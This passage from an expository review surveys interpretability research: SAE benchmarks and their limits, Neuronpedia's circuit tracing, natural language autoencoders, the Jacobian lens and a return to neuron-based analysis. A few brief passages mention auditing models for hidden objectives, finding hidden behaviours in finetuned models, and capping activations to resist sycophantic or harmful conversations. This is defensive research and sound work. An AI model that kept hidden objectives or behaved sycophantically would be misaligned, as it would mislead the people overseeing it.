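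Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and specific latents together in a hierarchy, reconstructed activations slightly worse than the leading designs. But at ordinary levels of sparsity they did best on five of the eight measures, including several that test whether an SAE separates different concepts.

Increasing an SAE's size from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and the scores for automatic labels, but it worsened feature absorption in most designs. In feature absorption, a latent for "starts with S" may fire on 95% of such words and miss the rest because more specific latents fire instead. This is hard to notice on a Neuronpedia page, which shows the texts where a latent fires but not those where it should have fired and didn't.

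SAEBench has limitations. Several of its measures need labelled concepts, so they examine only a small fraction of each SAE's latents. One of the Matryoshka design's advantages on Gemma 2 2B didn't appear on Pythia-160M. A high rank means only that an SAE beats other SAEs, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baselines outperform SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks.

The people behind Neuronpedia and SAELens helped produce this evidence as co-authors of SAEBench. SAEBench trained its SAEs with dictionary_learning instead of SAELens. Google DeepMind ran its harmful-intent test on SAEs it had made itself. Both groups had reasons to hope for better results, which makes the negative ones more credible.

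The studies are also less independent than they look. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, co-authored its report, the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and SAEBench. AxBench came from a separate group at Stanford.

### Are latents real units?

An SAE could fail at these tasks and still identify the model's basic units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, including Bloom, Tigges and Nanda, tested whether SAE latents are such units. If they were, a large enough SAE should give a complete list of them, and none should break into smaller parts.

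"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" introduces two methods. The first, SAE stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of the added latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed information. Others could only replace similar latents that the smaller SAE already had. The second method, the meta-SAE, is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. It split many latents into interpretable parts. For example, it split a latent for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

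The paper concludes that SAEs may still be useful and that researchers should choose a size to suit their task. A Neuronpedia page describes one latent of one SAE. A larger SAE for the same layer may divide the same concept differently, and there is no particular reason to treat either division as the right one.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. In their more realistic setting, where a few features are common and most are rare, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for every input, recovered 43%.

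The feature frequencies used in this test help explain the low figures. The most common 9% of features make up about 59% of all feature occurrences, so an SAE can rebuild much of the data by learning those and ignoring the rest. Ignoring rare features would still be a serious weakness for anyone who hopes to find rare but dangerous ones.

Even in the simpler setting, where every feature was equally common, BatchTopK (which lets the number of active latents vary between inputs) explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. So not all SAEs fail this way, and good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reached a similar conclusion with SynthSAEBench.

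Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real models while holding some parts at or near random values. The version that came closest to normal SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal SAEs, and 0.73 for editing facts, against 0.72. But this version was only partly random, because each decoder direction could move from its random starting point as long as their cosine similarity stayed at or above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A decoder direction could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to its starting point. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the SAE could still learn a great deal.

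The stricter versions did worse. With completely fixed random decoder directions, one SAE explained 58% of the variance instead of 85%, and another scored about 0.6 instead of 0.73 for editing facts. But in one comparison where a classifier could use only a single latent, an SAE with fixed random directions and a normal one both scored 0.70. With tens of thousands of latents, some will fit a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and that seems the right reading.

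### The case for SAEs as tools of discovery

In December 2025 Nanda and colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes the DeepMind team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. They recommend starting from a concrete problem, measuring progress on tasks with clear outcomes, and trying simple methods first. That month Google DeepMind also released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of SAEs and transcoders for its Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

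The two decisions are compatible if SAEs are mainly useful for exploration. Nearly all the tests above begin with a concept that has already been named, and a researcher who can name a concept can usually collect examples and train a linear probe. SAEs are more likely to help when nobody knows what to look for. A linear probe gives one direction that mixes everything useful for the task, while an SAE gives many separate latents that a researcher can inspect. DeepMind's question-mark latent is an example, because nobody had thought to build a detector for question marks.

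Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes. A latent that fires on ungrammatical text led them to suspect errors in CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences labelled for grammar. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of the labels in a sample. On the disputed examples, the latent was more accurate than a linear probe. Another latent that fires on punctuation led them to notice that the AI-written texts in a different dataset were more likely to end with a full stop.

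The main objection is that simpler methods can find the same things. Kantamneni and colleagues later used ordinary classifiers to identify both flaws. They found the second by running a classifier over 2.8 million tokens and seeing where it was most active. Marks mentions that searching the training data by meaning was also a good alternative to SAEs in an exercise where researchers had to uncover a model's hidden objective.

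But in both of Kantamneni and colleagues' cases, the researchers first found the flaw with an SAE, so they knew what to look for when they tried the simpler method. A fair comparison would give two groups the same dataset with hidden flaws, let only one use SAEs, and count the flaws each found in a day.

Training an SAE just to check one dataset would rarely be worthwhile, but researchers can use the pretrained SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 instead. Smith and colleagues point out that the SAE needn't have been trained on the model under study, since a flaw in the data will be there whichever model processes it. Kantamneni and colleagues consider Neuronpedia's existing labels and pages a practical advantage of SAEs over ordinary classifiers, for which a researcher would have to collect and read the strongest examples from scratch.

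## Circuit tracing and other methods added to Neuronpedia

Most of the experiments above tested one or a few latents from a single layer, but a model's answer usually depends on many layers. Since May 2025, Neuronpedia has let visitors trace how latents in different layers combined to produce a particular output. It has also added methods that don't use sparse latents. In late 2026, several researchers argued for going back to neurons.

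### How circuit tracing works

Each transformer layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which contains the neurons, then processes each token separately. Circuit tracing uses a transcoder to stand in for each MLP. If h is the MLP's input, the transcoder computes

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

where f is ReLU or a similar function and z is the list of latents. These are nearly the equations of an SAE, but an SAE rebuilds its own input, while ŷ is a prediction of the MLP's output.

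Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe the library that makes Neuronpedia's graphs. It works on one prompt at a time:

1. It runs the model and records which transcoder latents are active on each token.
2. It picks the outputs to explain. By default these are the ten likeliest next tokens, or fewer if a smaller number already covers 95% of the probability.
3. It calculates how much each input token and active latent contributed directly to every later latent and to the chosen outputs.
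4. It prunes the graph, which would otherwise be too dense to read. The user chooses how much of the total influence to keep.

Contributions inside a neural network don't normally combine by simple addition, so for the third step the library freezes the attention pattern (how much each token draws on the others) and the factors that rescale the activations. With these fixed at their values for this prompt, the input to each latent is an exact sum of earlier contributions.

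For example, suppose an early latent has an activation of 3, so it adds 3 times its decoder direction to the residual stream. If the dot product of that direction with a later latent's encoder direction is 0.5, the early latent contributes 1.5 to the later latent's input (ignoring the rescaling and any route through attention). If the later latent's total input is 2 and the token itself supplies 0.3, the remaining 0.2 might come from something the transcoders failed to reproduce.

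The graph includes this missing part as error nodes, which hold the difference between an MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. Error nodes keep the sums correct, but nobody can interpret them. If most of the influence in a graph starts at error nodes, the graph explains little.

### The Dallas example

*The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph for Gemma 2 2B on the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Latents for Texas become active, followed by latents that promote the word "Austin". The graph also contains direct paths from Dallas to Austin. Both routes lead to the same word, so the model's answer alone couldn't show that it uses both.

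A graph like this is only a hypothesis, which researchers usually test by steering the latents. Lin (2025) did this in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, using a slightly different wording of the question. Suppressing the "capital" latents made the model answer "Texas". Suppressing the Texas latents made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York, and adding a California latent produced "Sacramento".

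Lin calls the suppression results strong evidence but not proof, which seems right. "Albany" is probably the most informative answer, because the model still named a capital but got the state wrong, as we would expect if different latents represent the state and the need to name a capital. The test is less informative about the shortcuts. If they were strong enough on their own, the model should still have answered "Austin", but steering against a latent can do more than remove it, so we can't tell how much of the original answer depended on Texas.

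### From the release to the five-lab review

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the release of the tools on 29 May. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the circuit tracing library in the Anthropic Fellows programme, and Decode Research built the interface on Neuronpedia. The Gemma graphs used transcoders that Google DeepMind had already trained for Gemma Scope.

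Researchers had previously needed several tools to find, draw and test a circuit. According to Hanna and colleagues, earlier open-source work had stopped at models with 2 billion parameters. Their library can handle models with 14 billion. Anyone using Neuronpedia can get a graph for a small model in a few seconds without their own hardware.

Users had made almost 5,000 graphs by 13 June, or about 330 a day. The total was just over 7,000 by the review on 6 August, so the rate had fallen to roughly 40 a day. Many of the early graphs probably came from people trying out a new tool, and the totals don't measure how many graphs led to a finding.

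The graphs also needed better labels, since many latents in the later layers mainly predict the next token. Lin's new labelling method replaced the misleading label "citation numbers" with "say 8", and Neuronpedia used it for layers 16 to 25 of the Gemma 2 2B transcoders. Lin warned that the method might miss subtle patterns across longer passages, because it often uses lists of tokens without their full context.

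Researchers from Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind worked together on the August review. On GPT-2, they found that cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to the outputs of several later MLPs, generally did better than per-layer transcoders of similar size. The per-layer versions weren't dramatically worse, and they take less compute to train.

The review also describes what the graphs miss. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead show something closer to a lookup table, with separate latents for different combinations of inputs. A transcoder can therefore match the model's outputs and still give a misleading picture of how the model computes them.

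Each graph also covers a single prompt, so it can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Lindsey and colleagues write that error nodes are in many cases so common that they prevent researchers from tracing the important circuits.

In January 2026, circuit-tracer began to accept any model in Hugging Face's Transformers library, provided the user writes a short mapping, and Chanin and colleagues used this to bring Gemma 3 graphs to Neuronpedia. Three months later, the site added a method from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that also breaks attention into sparse units. Lin and colleagues explain that these graphs, available for Qwen3-1.7B, can show why a unit attends from one position to another. The original graphs couldn't show this because they took the attention pattern as given.

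### Do attribution graphs answer the critics?

These methods address only part of the criticism of SAEs. Circuit tracing gives researchers a causal hypothesis they can test, not just a list of texts that activate a latent. But the nodes are still sparse latents, so faults of SAEs such as feature absorption probably carry over. In March 2025, DeepMind's team lowered its expectations of transcoders as well as SAEs.

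The critics also asked whether SAEs beat a simpler method. For circuit tracing, the obvious baseline is a graph made from the model's own neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this baseline in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. On subject–verb agreement, their neuron circuits were about as small and as faithful to the model as circuits of SAE latents. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) goes further and describes many transcoder latents as "neurons in disguise".

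If this holds for harder behaviours, transcoders may not be worth training. Another advantage of neurons is that they are part of the model, so a graph that includes all of them has no reconstruction error.

### Methods that don't need SAEs

Neuronpedia had already begun to host other kinds of direction. It has concept directions from AxBench, which Wu and colleagues learned from labelled examples instead of extracting from an SAE. In January 2026 it added the Assistant Axis, a direction that tracks how closely a model is behaving like its usual assistant character. Visitors can compare an ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a version whose activations are capped so that they can't move too far along the axis. The capped version is better at resisting harmful or sycophantic conversations, though Chanin and colleagues say it is "not unbreakable".

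Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Neuronpedia added in May 2026, replace the latents with text. One model, the verbalizer, translates an activation into English, and another, the reconstructor, predicts the original activation from that text. Neuronpedia runs NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

An English explanation is much easier to read than thousands of latents, but it may not be true. Lin and Chanin warn that NLAs can confabulate, and they have asked for contributors to develop reliable tests. SAEs have a similar problem, since a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the explanation or latents used to produce it describe the model correctly.

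Lin and Chanin also gave the verbalizer the directions of SAE latents, and it sometimes produced reasonable labels. They don't know why this works. They also had the reconstructor turn existing labels into activations, but these almost always matched the latents' directions very poorly.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Neuronpedia added the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates what words a model is poised to say from its activations partway through. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains the basic measurement. One nudges the residual stream at layer ℓ and records how the final layer moves in response. Averaging over many prompts and positions gives a matrix, J_ℓ:

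J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

token scores = W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, norm is the model's final rescaling step, and W_U is the matrix it uses to score possible next tokens. If J_ℓ left every activation unchanged, this would be the logit lens, an older method that treats a middle layer as if it were the last. Neuronpedia's latent pages use much the same shortcut to list promoted tokens. The J-lens accounts for only the average effect of the later layers, so it can miss effects specific to one prompt.

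Neuronpedia illustrates the lens with the question "how many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" A Qwen model answers correctly without writing out any reasoning. The top entry in the lens is "spiders", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) argues that such representations form a small workspace, which the model can report on and use in flexible reasoning, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. The spider example fits this view but is weak evidence for it, because one correct intermediate word would also fit many other accounts of how models answer questions in two steps.

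Outside tests have had mixed results. One replication compared the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 by checking how highly each ranked the model's own next token. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. It also did worse at predicting tokens further ahead, a task that should have suited it better. The replication fitted the lens on 30 passages, compared with about 1,000 in the original work, but using 150 barely changed the outcome. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so these results aren't good evidence about larger, newer models.

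In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) had more success by running the method backwards on Qwen3-1.7B. Makwana used a few words related to a behaviour to derive directions that could make the model write in capitals or speak strangely. The directions were brittle for behaviours that a few words don't capture. Makwana ran everything on a MacBook and saved some work by using a lens that Neuronpedia had already fitted. The site offers fitted lenses for 36 models.

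Dropping the SAE doesn't remove the assumption that a direction corresponds to a concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) learned a single steering vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on the vector's strength. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. This is a problem for anyone who assumes a direction has one fixed meaning, whether it came from an SAE latent or from AxBench. It matters less for a method tested directly on the behaviour it is meant to change.

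Neuronpedia's underlying software has also become less tied to SAEs. Its interp-engine also runs the J-lens, NLAs and circuit tracing, and gives researchers 34 standard places to read or change activations across different models. Lin reports that on DeepSeek-V4-Flash it processes text over 40 times as fast as the standard Transformers library. In a J-lens demonstration on that model, it was about seven times faster, with the same outputs. Lin expects the extra speed to allow larger models and higher usage limits on the site, which would help people who can't afford their own hardware.

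### The return to neurons

SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, argues that researchers had misread much of the evidence for this. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model that seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons, and it became a standard example of superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the car feature from that combination, although one would expect some to do so if the network were storing it there.

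Cammarata blames much of the confusion on old architectures and weak tools. Most of the rest is what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually extends to related patterns. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" might well call the neuron polysemantic.

Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron, since strong negative activations can have their own meaning. For example, in a small OpenAI model on Neuronpedia, one neuron's strongest positive activations are on the Python keyword `for` and its strongest negative ones on the function `sorted`.

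The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata acknowledges that it depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. These caveats are large, because almost any neuron will look simpler if one ignores its weaker activations and treats loosely related ones as a single job.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives some justification for ignoring weak activations. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of what the neurons do. Given a description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, because even an overly broad description can pass. In a stricter test, activations simulated from the descriptions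 undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing a neuron. Tigges and colleagues still consider some neurons genuinely polysemantic.

The lead author, Curt Tigges, was Decode Research's science lead in 2025, so he helped build the SAE tools and now argues for working without them.

A third Goodfire project looked for groups of neurons that work together. For *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts and grouped neurons that were repeatedly important at the same time. One group of six neurons makes the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". Removing these six changed the model's predictions greatly, with a median KL divergence of 4.99 (0 means no change). When the researchers instead kept the group and removed all other neurons in the six MLPs except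 four that rank among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts, the median divergence was 0.053.

Shilov and colleagues found that some behaviours depend on small groups of neurons, but most prompts remain unexplained. On new prompts, groups of at most 128 neurons could account for at least one layer's contribution 10.3% of the time, compared with 3% for a random baseline. For 12 or more layers, the figure fell to 3.3%. Most of the groups handled common phrases or suppressed particular tokens, and only 3.7% handled retrieval and computation. The researchers examined only the last token of each prompt, so the method would miss mechanisms that work across several positions.

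Two posts from the Anthropic Fellows programme provide evidence from outside Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, use the J-lens to examine what a neuron adds to the output, as well as what makes it fire. One neuron promotes "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its automatic label doesn't mention John. In Shone and Dunlap's sample, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

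Their other post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests neurons on practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a weakness SAEs also showed in DeepMind's experiment. Neurons did about as well as trained methods at steering. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models, the kind of open-ended search where the case for SAEs is also strongest.

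In a response to the Goodfire work, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the labs knows whether the work applies to their closed models, though at least some of it probably does. The post adds that interpretability is partly meant to explain unexpected behaviour in new situations. A description based on a neuron's strongest activations in ordinary text may not hold there. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the outcome. OpenAI has discussed acquiring the company or forming a partnership with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

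If neurons prove good enough, SAELens would be much less useful, because neurons need no extra training. Neuronpedia would be less affected, because neurons need example texts and labels just as latents do. The site began with GPT-2's neurons and already lists MLP neurons among its releases.
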